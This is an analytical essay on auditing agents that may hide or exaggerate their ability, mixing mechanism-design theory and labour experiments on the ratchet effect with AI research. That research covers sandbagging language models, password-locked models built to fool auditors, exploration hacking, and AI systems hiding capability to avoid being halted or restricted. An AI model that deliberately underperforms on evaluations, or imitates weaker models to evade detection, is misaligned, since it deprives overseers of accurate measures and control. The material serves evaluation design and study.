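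Some checks can instead expose understatement. Ball and Kattwinkel apply their model to a seller who can partly verify which market segment a buyer belongs to, as with student discounts. Someone who falsely claims the discount is understating what he would pay, and he may be unable to produce a student card. Suppose students pay 40, and a non-student who values the product at 100 would pass the check half the time and otherwise leave with nothing. Posing as a student is then worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 to him, so he has no reason to lie if the regular price is at most 70. The seller could charge him only 40 without a check and 100 with a perfect one.

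To catch concealment, an auditor needs a test that an honest weak agent passes more often than a strong agent pretending to be weak. Clinical neuropsychologists use a multiple-choice test of this kind with patients who may be feigning memory loss or other impairments. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with two options each will get about 50 right, and will get 35 or fewer right only about twice in a thousand attempts. A score that low therefore suggests that the patient knew the answers and avoided them.

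*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the below-chance test to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), observed the same habit in Llama-3-8B. An odd preference for one position could reveal that a model is underperforming deliberately, but the follow-up concedes that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. An agent can also evade the below-chance test by guessing.

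### Setting permissions when a system can score low

An auditor that can't detect concealment can still try to remove the incentive for it. Bergemann and colleagues work out how to do this when an AI system's evaluation score determines what the system may do. In their model, the system has a capability *c* between 0 and 1 and can take any action up to *c*. Circumstances are represented by a number *θ*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and which only the system observes. The human wants the action to equal *θ*, while the system prefers *θ* + *b*, where the bias *b* measures how far its aims differ from the human's. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it prefers. The designer of the rules knows how bias varies with capability but doesn't know the system's capability.

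After the evaluation, the designer sets a cap, which is the highest action the system may take. It could represent a limit on spending, tool use or what the system can authorise. The system takes its preferred action unless that exceeds the cap or its own capability.

If the designer knew the system's capability, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − *b* and *c*. More biased systems need tighter caps. For example, if the bias is 0.25 and the system is capable enough, the best cap is 0.75. It restrains the system whenever *θ* is above 0.5, and 0.75 is the average value of *θ* in that range. The cap reduces the human's expected loss from 0.0625 to 0.0417.

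The system can lower its score but not raise it, and because its bias is upward, it never prefers a tighter cap. Honest scoring is therefore a best strategy if and only if the cap never falls as the score rises. If the cap did fall at some point, a system able to score above that point could deliberately score lower to get a looser cap.

How bias changes with capability determines whether this restriction leaves the designer worse off. Suppose more capable systems are less biased, with *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*. A system of capability 1 has a bias of 0.1 and should get a cap of 0.9, while one of capability 0.9 has a bias of 0.14 and should get a cap of 0.86. The weaker system would benefit from the looser cap but can't score high enough to get it. Because the best caps already rise with capability, the designer does as well as if it knew every system's capability.

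A system can gain by hiding its ability when more capable systems are more biased. In one example that Bergemann and colleagues plot, *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. The ideal cap is then the smaller of *c* and 1.1 − 0.4*c*, which rises to about 0.79 and then falls to 0.70 for the most capable system. That system can get a cap of about 0.79 by posing as a weaker one. The last column of the table applies their formula to a population in which capabilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally common.

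| Capability | Bias | Ideal cap if capability were known | Loosest cap available by underperforming | Best cap that keeps scores honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The designer can remedy this by giving the same cap to every system above a certain capability, which economists call pooling. A more capable system then gains nothing by scoring low. But the common cap is too tight for systems with capabilities between 0.75 and 0.88 and too loose for those above. The evaluation also becomes pointless, because the designer would do equally well by announcing a single cap of 0.75 for everyone and running no evaluation.

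In this example, pooling does little harm. The human's expected loss from the most capable system is 0.0547, compared with 0.0540 under its ideal cap. Pooling does more harm when bias differs sharply between systems. Suppose half of all systems have capability 0.8 and no bias, and the other half have capability 1 and a bias of 0.5. If the designer could tell them apart, it would set a cap of 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The best common cap is 0.65, which raises the human's expected loss from each unbiased system more than fivefold, from 0.0027 to 0.0147.

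Bias may also rise and then fall, for instance if moderately capable systems are the least aligned. In another of the plotted examples, bias is 0.08 at a capability of 0.5, 0.48 at 0.75 and 0.08 again at 1. The designer then puts systems in the middle of the range under one cap but loosens the cap for the most capable systems, because they can prove that they are not in the middle. Bergemann and colleagues find the best schedule by fitting a non-increasing curve to the squared bias, a procedure called ironing. With capabilities again spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, systems between about 0.57 and 0.84 share a cap of 0.57, and the cap then rises to 0.92.

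A rule that forbids deployment above a capability threshold is an extreme case of a cap that falls as the score rises. Published safety frameworks are less strict, but they can still reward a low score. OpenAI's framework, which Bergemann and colleagues quote, delays deployment of a model that reaches its "High" threshold until its risks have been sufficiently reduced.

The model is deliberately simple and assumes that the designer knows a great deal. The three cases call for quite different rules, but nobody has measured how the bias of real systems varies with their capability. The analysis also covers only a single evaluation. Over several rounds, an agent may hide ability even when a low score brings no immediate benefit, because of the ratchet effect.

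### When hiding is costly and sometimes detected

In that model, the test-taker loses nothing by underperforming, and the designer never detects it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers what happens when neither is true. The paper is mainly about bargaining between humans and AI, but one of its results concerns evaluations.

An AI in this game may or may not be highly capable and may or may not be aligned with human interests, and its capability is independent of its alignment. A capable AI can show its capability or hide it, but hiding lowers its payoff, and the evaluation detects hiding with probability *η*. Humans then either halt the AI or let it continue. Mohseni assumes that they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because the expected harm from misaligned ones outweighs the expected benefit from aligned ones.

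If continuing is worth *V* to the AI, hiding is worthwhile whenever the loss it imposes on the AI is less than (1 − *η*)*V*. With *V* at 10 and a loss of 2, the evaluation would have to detect at least 80% of attempts to deter them. Aligned AIs have the same incentive, since they also lose by being halted. Mohseni proves that if the loss from hiding meets this condition and capable AIs are not too common, all capable AIs hide in every equilibrium in which nobody randomises. An auditor that catches an AI hiding its capability therefore has no evidence about whether it is aligned.

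Humans still let apparently weak AIs continue as long as capable ones are not too common. This condition can hold even when most AIs are capable. If a weak AI is worth 1 to humans, a capable one is worth −1 on average, and the evaluation detects half of all hiding, then up to two-thirds of AIs can be capable.

In this game, humans halt a capable AI whether it is honest about its capability or caught hiding it, so it loses only the cost of hiding by trying. A further penalty of 10 for being caught would lower the detection rate needed in the example from 80% to 40%. Offering honest capable AIs a restricted deployment worth 4, and halting only those caught hiding, would achieve the same reduction. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to conceal what it can do.

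Any such scheme requires the auditor to distinguish hiding from inability. An auditor that often mistakes inability for hiding will also penalise honest weak agents.

### Trying to detect underperformance

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well auditors can detect language models that hide their abilities. A red team of three or four researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform. A blue team of similar size had to work out which two, and on which tasks.

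Each of the two underperforming models had a password that restored its full ability, so the red team could prove that the ability was there. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on cybersecurity exercises. The red team gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The third, Yew, was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

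The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the five models without training them, and it classified only one correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was underperforming, and it concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then identified Cedar as underperforming and cleared one honest model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak. Its final score was two out of five, compared with an average of two and a half for random guessing.

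The next table summarises the main methods, including some results that the researchers obtained only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Underperforming models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar; ambiguous signs in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Little effect on Cedar; Oak gained 8 percentage points | Some gained as much or more |
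| Probing internal activity for signs of deception | Flagged Cedar but not Oak | Double negatives set off false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Restored full performance in both | Some gained 10 points or more |
| Training on a different task | Worked on Cedar but not Oak | The blue team's honest reference model also improved |
| Training not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement |

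Transcripts revealed so little because the red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the answers of a real, weaker model. Asked how many objects in a list were musical instruments, Cedar answered 8, the weaker model answered 6, and Cedar with its password gave the correct answer of 11. Cedar's wrong answer looked like an ordinary mistake. In an earlier trial game, the red team had trained one of its models on responses from a model instructed to underperform, and some of the resulting errors were obviously deliberate.

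The false alarms had a different cause. The blue team expected the five models to be more capable than its reference model, so it became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the reference model and was performing at its full ability. The blue team had no benchmark for a model's true ability.

The probes were the most useful method in the first phase. The blue team trained these simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had been told to play an honest or a dishonest character. On many tasks, the classifiers rated Cedar as more deceptive than the reference model. The blue team gave this little weight because it couldn't be sure what the classifiers had learned and had seen them react to double negatives in honest models.

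### Why one correct answer was enough

In the second phase, the blue team trained each model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. The team reasoned that one worked example would teach an honest model little but might stop a capable one from holding back. Cedar improved on every task the team tried, roughly in proportion to how much ability it had been hiding. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

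Some honest models improved too, because ordinary prompting hadn't brought out everything they could do. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it had been underperforming. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly perfect scores after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. A gain can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain was probably not hidden ability.

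Training on a correct answer is therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving that it took place. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove underperformance in the short term. An auditor who does this has less need to give the agent incentives for honesty, because the training weakens the agent's ability to choose a low score. The score after training is still only a lower limit on the agent's ability, but a higher one. In Green and Laffont's terms, the training shortens the list of types that a strong agent can pass for. Bergemann and colleagues make a similar suggestion about adding random noise to a model's weights, which sometimes disrupts underperformance. In the auditing game, however, noise produced only small and inconsistent gains, and it often improved the same models even after their passwords had unlocked them.

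The contest involved one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial game, so it can't establish how often any method works. The red team also trained models directly to underperform, as a developer trying to fool an auditor might. A model that chose on its own to underperform might be easier to catch because it revealed its reasoning, or harder because it adapted to the auditor's methods. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock by training.

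The method also requires somebody to produce a correct answer, which may be impossible for open-ended research. An auditor could instead use reinforcement learning, which lets a model try many approaches and strengthens those that succeed. But this training can't strengthen an approach the model never tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) created models that resisted it by underperforming selectively while maintaining their performance on related tasks, as described in *Exploration Hacking*.

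### Whether models respond to incentives

The red team's models underperformed because the team trained them to, whereas the theory assumes that an agent hides its ability if and only if it gains by doing so.

Some evidence suggests that language models react to the consequences of a score. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a capability. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about an evaluation's consequences can produce this behaviour in models not trained to deceive. The researchers searched for cues that would strengthen the effect, so their results show that models can be pushed into underperforming, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

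Measuring that rate is difficult when nobody knows a model's true ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by asking the same kind of question with and without a warning. The warning says that the model has already answered ten questions correctly, and that models which answer more than ten will have the relevant capability removed. A drop in accuracy when the warning is present can indicate underperformance without an outside estimate of the model's ability.

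*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' behaviour with an exact theoretical prediction from a well-known game of cheap talk, in which messages can't be verified and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the adviser wants it to be slightly higher, by *b*.

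Only vague reports can be credible in equilibrium, because the adviser would inflate precise ones if the receiver believed them. When *b* is 0.12, the adviser in the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26. The receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 prefers an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport which range the number is in.

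Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the adviser's role to eight language models and collected more than 39,000 messages. The models typically reported the true number plus *b* rather than becoming vague, so anyone who knew the size of the exaggeration could work out the true number. When the models' interests differed from the receiver's, their messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 means revealing everything, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in equilibrium. The models' scores exclude one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

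After the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models gave the strategic answer, a correct range, in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and on *b*. The other four almost never did. This doesn't prove that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium, since the formula is standard and probably appeared in their training data. But an inability to give vaguer reports can't fully explain why they gave precise ones in the original game.

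The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to subtract the exaggeration. With *b* at 0.12, a model that reported the number plus *b* lost 0.0144 on average, while one that followed the equilibrium would have lost 0.0496. Because vaguer messages would have lowered the models' payoff, the results don't show that the models sacrificed payoff for honesty, or what they would do if vagueness raised it.

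In *The Confidence Game*, bluffing meant claiming too much. It benefited the language model, which bluffed often, though less than the theory predicts. An auditor estimating how many failures are deliberate can't assume that every able model will fail when failing benefits it, or that none will. The share that do greatly affects what the auditor should conclude from a failed test. In the population at the start of this section, if one able agent in twenty fails a level-4 test on purpose, about 3% of the agents that fail could have passed. If nineteen in twenty do, the figure is about 39%, almost the same as the share of able agents before any test.

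## Rising difficulty: when harder tests reward honesty and when they punish it

Over several rounds, an agent's best strategy also depends on how the tests get harder. When difficulty rises on a fixed timetable, the best strategy depends on how long an exaggeration can go undetected. If good results bring harder tests, an able agent may prefer to look weak.

### How long an easy start protects a liar

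Suppose an agent of ability 3 claims to be a 5, and the auditor has announced tests of levels 1 to 5, one per round, in rising order. Until the agent fails a test, the false claim brings it 1 more per round than an honest report would. It passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9, its gain is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

The fine arrives three rounds after the lie, so each unit counts for only 0.9³ = 0.729 when the agent decides what to report. To deter the lie, the fine must be at least 2.71 / 0.729, or about 3.72. If the auditor had started with the level-5 test, the agent would have failed before gaining anything, and any fine would have deterred the lie.

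The next table repeats the calculation for every agent that might falsely claim to be a 5. The last column assumes that an agent gains 1 per round for each level by which it exaggerates.

| True ability | Round of first failure | Fine needed if any lie gains 1 a round | Fine needed if each level gains 1 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.11 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.35 | 7.04 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.72 | 7.43 |
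| 4 | 5 | 5.24 | 5.24 |

In a single round, the weakest agent is the most tempted to make any given claim. But when tests get harder over time, an agent closer to the claimed level can keep lying for longer, so the auditor may have to set the fine to deter an agent of middling ability rather than the weakest.

Much of the liar's advantage comes from knowing the order of the tests. Suppose the auditor runs the same five tests in a secret random order. Two of the five would expose an agent that is a 3 but claims to be a 5, so the agent has a 40% chance of failing in the first round. Its expected gain from lying falls to 0.95, and a fine of 1.05 is enough to deter the lie.

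Under a fixed test timetable, agents have no reason to conceal anything if the auditor fines only failures at or below the level an agent claimed and if rewards never fall as demonstrated ability rises.

### Reasons to start easy anyway

Hard tests usually cost more, so giving an easier test first can save money. If a level-5 test costs 10 and a level-3 test costs 1, giving the level-5 test to 100 agents who claim to be level 5 costs 1,000. Giving them all the level-3 test first adds 100 but saves 10 for each agent who fails it, so it saves money overall if more than ten fail. This is less likely when fines already keep agents honest, because then only agents who misjudged themselves fail the level-3 test.

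Hard tests can also do damage when a weak agent takes them. A hospital doesn't test whether a trainee can perform heart surgery by having her operate on a patient, because failing could harm the patient.

Ability may also grow, in which case a level-5 test in the first round measures only the agent's starting ability. But growth also helps liars. Suppose the agent of ability 3 improves by one level every second round, so that its ability over five rounds is 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. It passes every test on the rising timetable, and the auditor never learns that the agent's claim was false at the time.

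The remaining reason concerns trust. Partners who don't know each other often begin with small dealings, so that a betrayal does little harm. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies such relationships when the partners can revise their plans as they go. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) studies partners who settle in advance how fast the stakes will grow. In that case, it quickly becomes clear which partners are good and which are bad, and two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

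Faster growth in order size can delay cheating and increase the buyer's loss, as an example with invented payoffs shows. A buyer pays for each order in advance. A supplier that delivers keeps a fifth of the payment as profit, while one that vanishes keeps all of it. A patient supplier with a discount factor of 0.9 does better to deliver forever. An impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5 will eventually vanish, and the buyer would prefer that to happen early. If the first order is 100 and orders grow by half each round, delivering once and then vanishing is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 95 to the impatient supplier, so it vanishes with the first payment of 100. If orders double each round, delivering once and then vanishing is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 120, so the supplier delivers the first order. With order size capped at 1,000, it delivers three times and vanishes with the fourth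 payment, which is 800.

In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson reach a similar conclusion about the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They assume that some people will cooperate if their opponent seems likely enough to do the same. When the game is played twice, players cooperate more if the stakes are larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger".

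An auditor can apply the same idea to the test timetable by raising the reward as the tests get harder. If it pays a fifth of the extra reward for a claim of 5 after the level-1 test, two-fifths after the level-2 test and so on, the liar of ability 3 gains only 1.05 before it fails, and the necessary fine drops from 3.72 to 1.43. But each honest 5 loses 1.81 over the first four rounds while it waits for tests hard enough to prove its claim.

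### Why showing ability can cost more than it pays

Responsive escalation can punish honesty, because an agent that shows its ability gets a harder test next. Suppose an able agent gains 5 this round by showing its ability instead of hiding it, but the harder test next round reduces its payoff by 8 through effort, expense and risk of failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is equivalent to 7.2 today, so honesty leaves the agent 2.2 worse off and it hides its ability. It would show its ability only if its discount factor were below 0.625.

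This is the ratchet effect, and it can occur even when the loss in each round is small. If the higher demands reduce the agent's payoff by only 1 per round but never end, the discounted loss totals 9, which is more than the 5 it earns by being honest. If the last round is known, the agent shows its ability only when seven or fewer rounds remain.

A long future therefore discourages exaggeration but encourages agents to hide ability. An agent with many rounds ahead has more to lose if an audit exposes an exaggeration, and more to gain by keeping the auditor's expectations low. An auditor that relies on long relationships so that it can run fewer checks may be giving agents more reason to hide what they can do.

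The idea comes from the study of central planning, where factory managers learned that beating this year's target earned them a higher one next year. Martin Weitzman put it into a formula in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). A manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above target. Apart from planned growth, next year's target equals this year's plus a share *λ* of the amount by which output exceeded it. An extra unit of output this year brings in *b* now, but it raises next year's target by *λ*, and part of that increase carries over into every later target. After subtracting these later losses, the extra unit is worth

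*b* × (1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δ* + *δλ*),

where *δ* is the discount factor. If *δ* is 0.9 and the planner adds half of any excess to the next target, a manager keeps only 18% of the advertised bonus.

Weitzman's planner follows its formula mechanically. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole let the planner write a new incentive scheme each period, using what it has learned from the firm's output. The firm anticipates this, so the planner must decide how much to pay for information it will later use against the firm.

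In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed how hard it can be to get firms to disclose honestly. In their model, only the firm knows its efficiency, and the regulator can sign contracts for just one period at a time. A firm that reveals high efficiency gets a second contract that leaves it no extra profit. When efficiency can take any value in a range, no first contract makes every type of firm reveal itself. The regulator could offer efficient firms a large reward at the start, but that would attract less efficient firms, which could take the reward and leave.

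The ratchet effect can arise without hidden ability. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* considers an agent and a principal who are equally unsure how hard a job is. If the agent slacks unnoticed, the principal takes the poor results to mean that the job is hard, which improves the agent's prospects. Stronger incentives can counter this, but they tempt the agent to overwork now and quit once the principal concludes that the job is easy. An auditor that judges a new test's difficulty by how agents perform on it faces much the same risk.

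### Evidence from experiments

For a century, people have told anecdotes about workers who hold back so that their employer won't cut the piece rate. These anecdotes are hard to confirm because an observer in a real factory rarely knows how much a worker could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2016) got around this in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* by measuring what people produced when they had no reason to hold back.

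Participants at Texas Tech University stuffed and sealed envelopes for the alumni association, for pay, in two ten-minute periods. In the baseline group, 42 people earned 20 cents per envelope throughout. They averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second, because practice had made them faster. Another 45 people had the same terms, except that anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second.

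Most participants earned more by stopping at 29. According to the experiment's figures, someone as fast as the best baseline workers would earn $18.40 by holding back in the first period and $17.10 by working as hard as they could in both. The difference was larger for a worker at the median in each period, who would earn $14.70 by holding back and $11.25 otherwise.

Two other groups worked in teams of seven. Their rate fell only if at least four members exceeded 29, and then it fell for everyone. One of these groups also had three minutes to talk in private before starting.

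| Condition | Average output, first period | Share at 29 or below | Share at exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Rate depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Rate depends on the team | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Rate depends on the team, after talking | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

When the rate depended on individual output, most people held back. In the silent teams, each member could hope that others would hold back instead, and output was about the same as in the baseline. The ratchet effect returned when team members could talk, although the evidence is weaker for lower average output than for bunching just under the threshold.

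Cardella and Depew also found that people who held back were less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less. An agent that conceals its ability for long enough may lose some of that ability.

The participants knew the exact threshold and could be sure that the experimenters would apply it. The results therefore show how people respond when an auditor has announced responsive escalation, but provide little evidence about agents who have to guess what will follow a good result.

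*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which workers of high or low ability chose a high or low output, and the firm could then charge them more in the second period. Many high-ability workers chose the low output to avoid the higher charge. This behavior nearly disappeared when firms had to compete for workers, or workers for jobs.

Not all results fit the theory as neatly. Cardella and Depew report that Ananish Chaudhuri (1998) found most able agents showing their ability in the first period. But the principals in that experiment seldom raised their demands afterwards, so the agents had little to fear. David Cooper and colleagues (1999) did find the predicted effect, among both students and managers of Chinese firms, and Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer (2015) found it among workers at a tree-planting company.

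Records from ordinary workplaces are harder to interpret. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a dynamic model to show that the statistical tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where none exists, so a target that rises after a good year isn't enough to prove that anyone held back.

### Choosing the next test from the last result

A computerised exam that follows a right answer with a harder question also escalates in response to results. In *Optimal adaptive testing*, Deb and Stewart (2018) study whether the candidate should try on every question. In their model, an auditor has a fixed number of rounds and a set of possible tests. It commits to a plan for which test follows each sequence of passes and failures, and which sequences lead to approval. The agent knows its own ability and decides in each round how hard to try. Trying is no burden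 in itself, but it affects the chance of passing and so which tests come next.

The auditor wants to approve certain types, called good, and reject the rest, called bad. Its payoff is 1 for approving a good type, -1 for approving a bad type, and 0 for any rejection. Every agent wants approval.

If agents always did their best, choosing tests would often be simple. One test is more informative than another if the auditor could reproduce the second test's results by adding random errors to the first's. When one test is more informative than all the others, a theorem by David Blackwell implies that the auditor should use it in every round.

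Deb and Stewart prove that the same holds for agents that may fail on purpose, as long as every good type does at least as well as every bad type on every test, a condition they call group monotonicity. The auditor then uses the most informative test throughout and approves agents that pass it often enough. No agent can gain by failing, since only the number of passes counts.

One of their examples, with a single round, shows what can happen without the condition.

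| Type | Share of agents | Chance of passing test A | Chance of passing test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, first kind | 30% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Good, second kind | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Bad | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Test A is more informative than test B, because the auditor could imitate B by running A and then passing, at random, a tenth of those who passed and six-tenths of those who failed. If all agents tried, the best use of test A would be to approve those who *fail* it, since good agents who fail make up 31% of the population and bad agents who fail make up 30%. But every agent can fail on purpose, so under that rule every agent would. Approving those who pass test A lets in good agents making up 19% of the population and bad agents making up 20%, which is worse than approving nobody. Approving those who pass test B lets in 20.5% and 20%, so the auditor does slightly better with the less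 informative test, because agents have a reason to try on it.

Group monotonicity is also close to necessary. Whenever some bad type outperforms some good type on a test, Deb and Stewart can construct a situation in which that test is the most informative available but using it in every round is a mistake.

The levels in the running example satisfy the condition, since a stronger agent passes everything that a weaker one does, so the theorem doesn't support escalation here. If the auditor only wants to know whether an agent is at least a 4, it should use level-4 tests throughout. Escalation needs another justification, such as a reward that depends on the exact level, or one of the reasons for starting with easy tests.

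When no single test is the most informative, the ratchet effect can return even under group monotonicity. In another example, an auditor has three rounds to find good agents of two kinds, excellent and fair. Excellent agents always pass the main test, while fair agents pass it 20% of the time. Fair agents pass a second test 15% of the time, and bad agents almost never pass it. The auditor begins with the main test, repeats it after a pass, and switches to the second test after a failure, since a failure proves that the agent isn't excellent. A fair agent that passes the first round then has a 16% chance of approval, because the auditor now expects excellence. One that fails the first round has a 28% chance, so a fair agent does better by failing it on purpose.

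Deliberate failure can be useful to the auditor. Suppose that 6% of agents are excellent, 44% are fair and half are bad, and that the auditor wants to approve the excellent and fair ones. Excellent agents always pass test A, and the others pass it half the time. On test B, excellent and fair agents pass half the time and bad ones 40% of the time. If agents always tried, the best plan would be to give test B three times and approve those who pass at least twice, which would approve half of the excellent and fair agents and 35% of the bad ones. Deb and Stewart describe a better plan. An agent that passes test A in the first round must pass it twice more to be approved. An agent that fails in each of the first two rounds is approved if it passes test B in the third. Excellent agents pass test A all three times. The others fail the first two rounds on purpose so that their approval depends only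 on test B, which half of the fair agents and 40% of the bad ones pass. The auditor's average payoff rises from 0.074 to 0.080.

In this plan, an agent that deliberately fails the first test is in effect asking for the easier route. An auditor that collects reports could instead let each agent choose its route. Deb and Stewart find that offering such a menu can help when no test is the most informative. The auditor never needs to offer more routes than there are good types.

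All of this assumes that agents want approval. A developer whose system would face restrictions if it scored well wants it to score badly, and Deb and Stewart show with a further example that their main result can fail when some agents prefer rejection. An auditor can use their theorem to stop agents from gaming their way to a good verdict, but it offers little help with agents that want a bad one.

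### Making it safe to do well

The simplest remedy for the ratchet effect is to fix the timetable in advance, but this wastes tests. If abilities 1 to 5 are equally common, an auditor that chooses each test based on the previous result can identify an agent's ability with 2.4 tests on average, starting at level 3 and moving up or down. A fixed timetable has to include four tests, one at each level from 2 to 5.

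Even when the tests are fixed, agents may fail on purpose if the verdict treats some failures better than passes. Deb and Stewart give a case with three fixed tests in which the auditor does best under such a verdict. Everyone can pass the first test. One kind of good agent is certain to pass the second and another kind the third, while bad agents have an even chance on each. Approving anyone who passes the second or the third lets in every good agent and 75% of bad ones. Under the better rule, the first result determines which later test an agent has to pass, and only 50% of bad agents get in. But one kind of good agent then has to fail the first test on purpose to be judged on the test it is certain to pass. An auditor that wants to read each result as a measure of ability has to give up that gain or ask agents which test they want to count.

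A less drastic remedy is to limit how far a good result can raise later demands. In the example where honesty raises the agent's payoff by 5 now, the agent will show its ability if the harder test lowers its payoff next round by no more than 5 / 0.9 = 5.56, instead of by 8. For demands that build up over many years, Weitzman's formula shows how small the increases must be. The figures below use a discount factor of 0.9.

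| Share of the excess added to the next target | Share of the bonus that an extra unit is really worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 18% |
| 1.00 | 10% |

Adding even a tenth of the excess to the next target removes almost half of the incentive, and more than nine-tenths for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. In the envelope experiment, which lasted only two periods, a moderate rate cut would have done less harm. Before accounting for effort, a worker at the median in both periods would have earned slightly more by working as hard as possible if the rate had fallen to 18 cents, and slightly less if it had fallen to 17.

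The auditor can instead keep the harder test and attach a reward to it. In the example with a loss of 8, a reward of 2.44 in the next round makes up the difference. Rewarding agents for passing the test is safer than rewarding them for agreeing to take it, because a weaker agent could otherwise exaggerate its abilities just to get the reward. If an honest agent passes only 80% of the time, the reward for passing has to rise to 3.06. The auditor needs money or privileges that it is free to hand out, and a regulator whose purpose is to restrict capable systems may have little of either.

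An auditor can sometimes raise the standard based on how well agents do as a group, so that a single agent's result has little effect on its own future tests. In Cardella and Depew's experiment, the teams that didn't talk worked at nearly full speed. The results for teams that talked suggest that group standards would be less reliable in an industry with a few firms that know each other well. Competition among buyers also helps, because a supplier that has proved its quality can take the proof to a second buyer if the first demands too much, but an AI developer usually can't choose another regulator.

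### When the tests run out

An auditor that keeps escalating will eventually need a test harder than any it has. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached this point in 2026. It measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

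In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

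Five tasks give little evidence about a model's success rate. If the tasks were independent, a model that succeeds at only 55% of such tasks would still complete all five about once in twenty attempts. A model with a 91% success rate would have about the same chance of completing all 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The limit on test difficulty also changes what agents gain by lying. Suppose abilities in the running example go up to 7 but the hardest test is still level 5. An agent with ability 5 can then claim 7, and no audit rate or fine will deter it, because it passes every test. The auditor can remove this incentive by giving the same reward for every claim of 5 or above, but then the strongest agents gain nothing by reporting their full ability.

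If harder tests are coming, the auditor can promise to use them to check today's claims. The liar is then in the same position as one who faces easy tests at first. If lying gains 1 per round, the fine must be 3.72, as before, when the new test is three rounds away, and 18.7 when it is ten rounds away.

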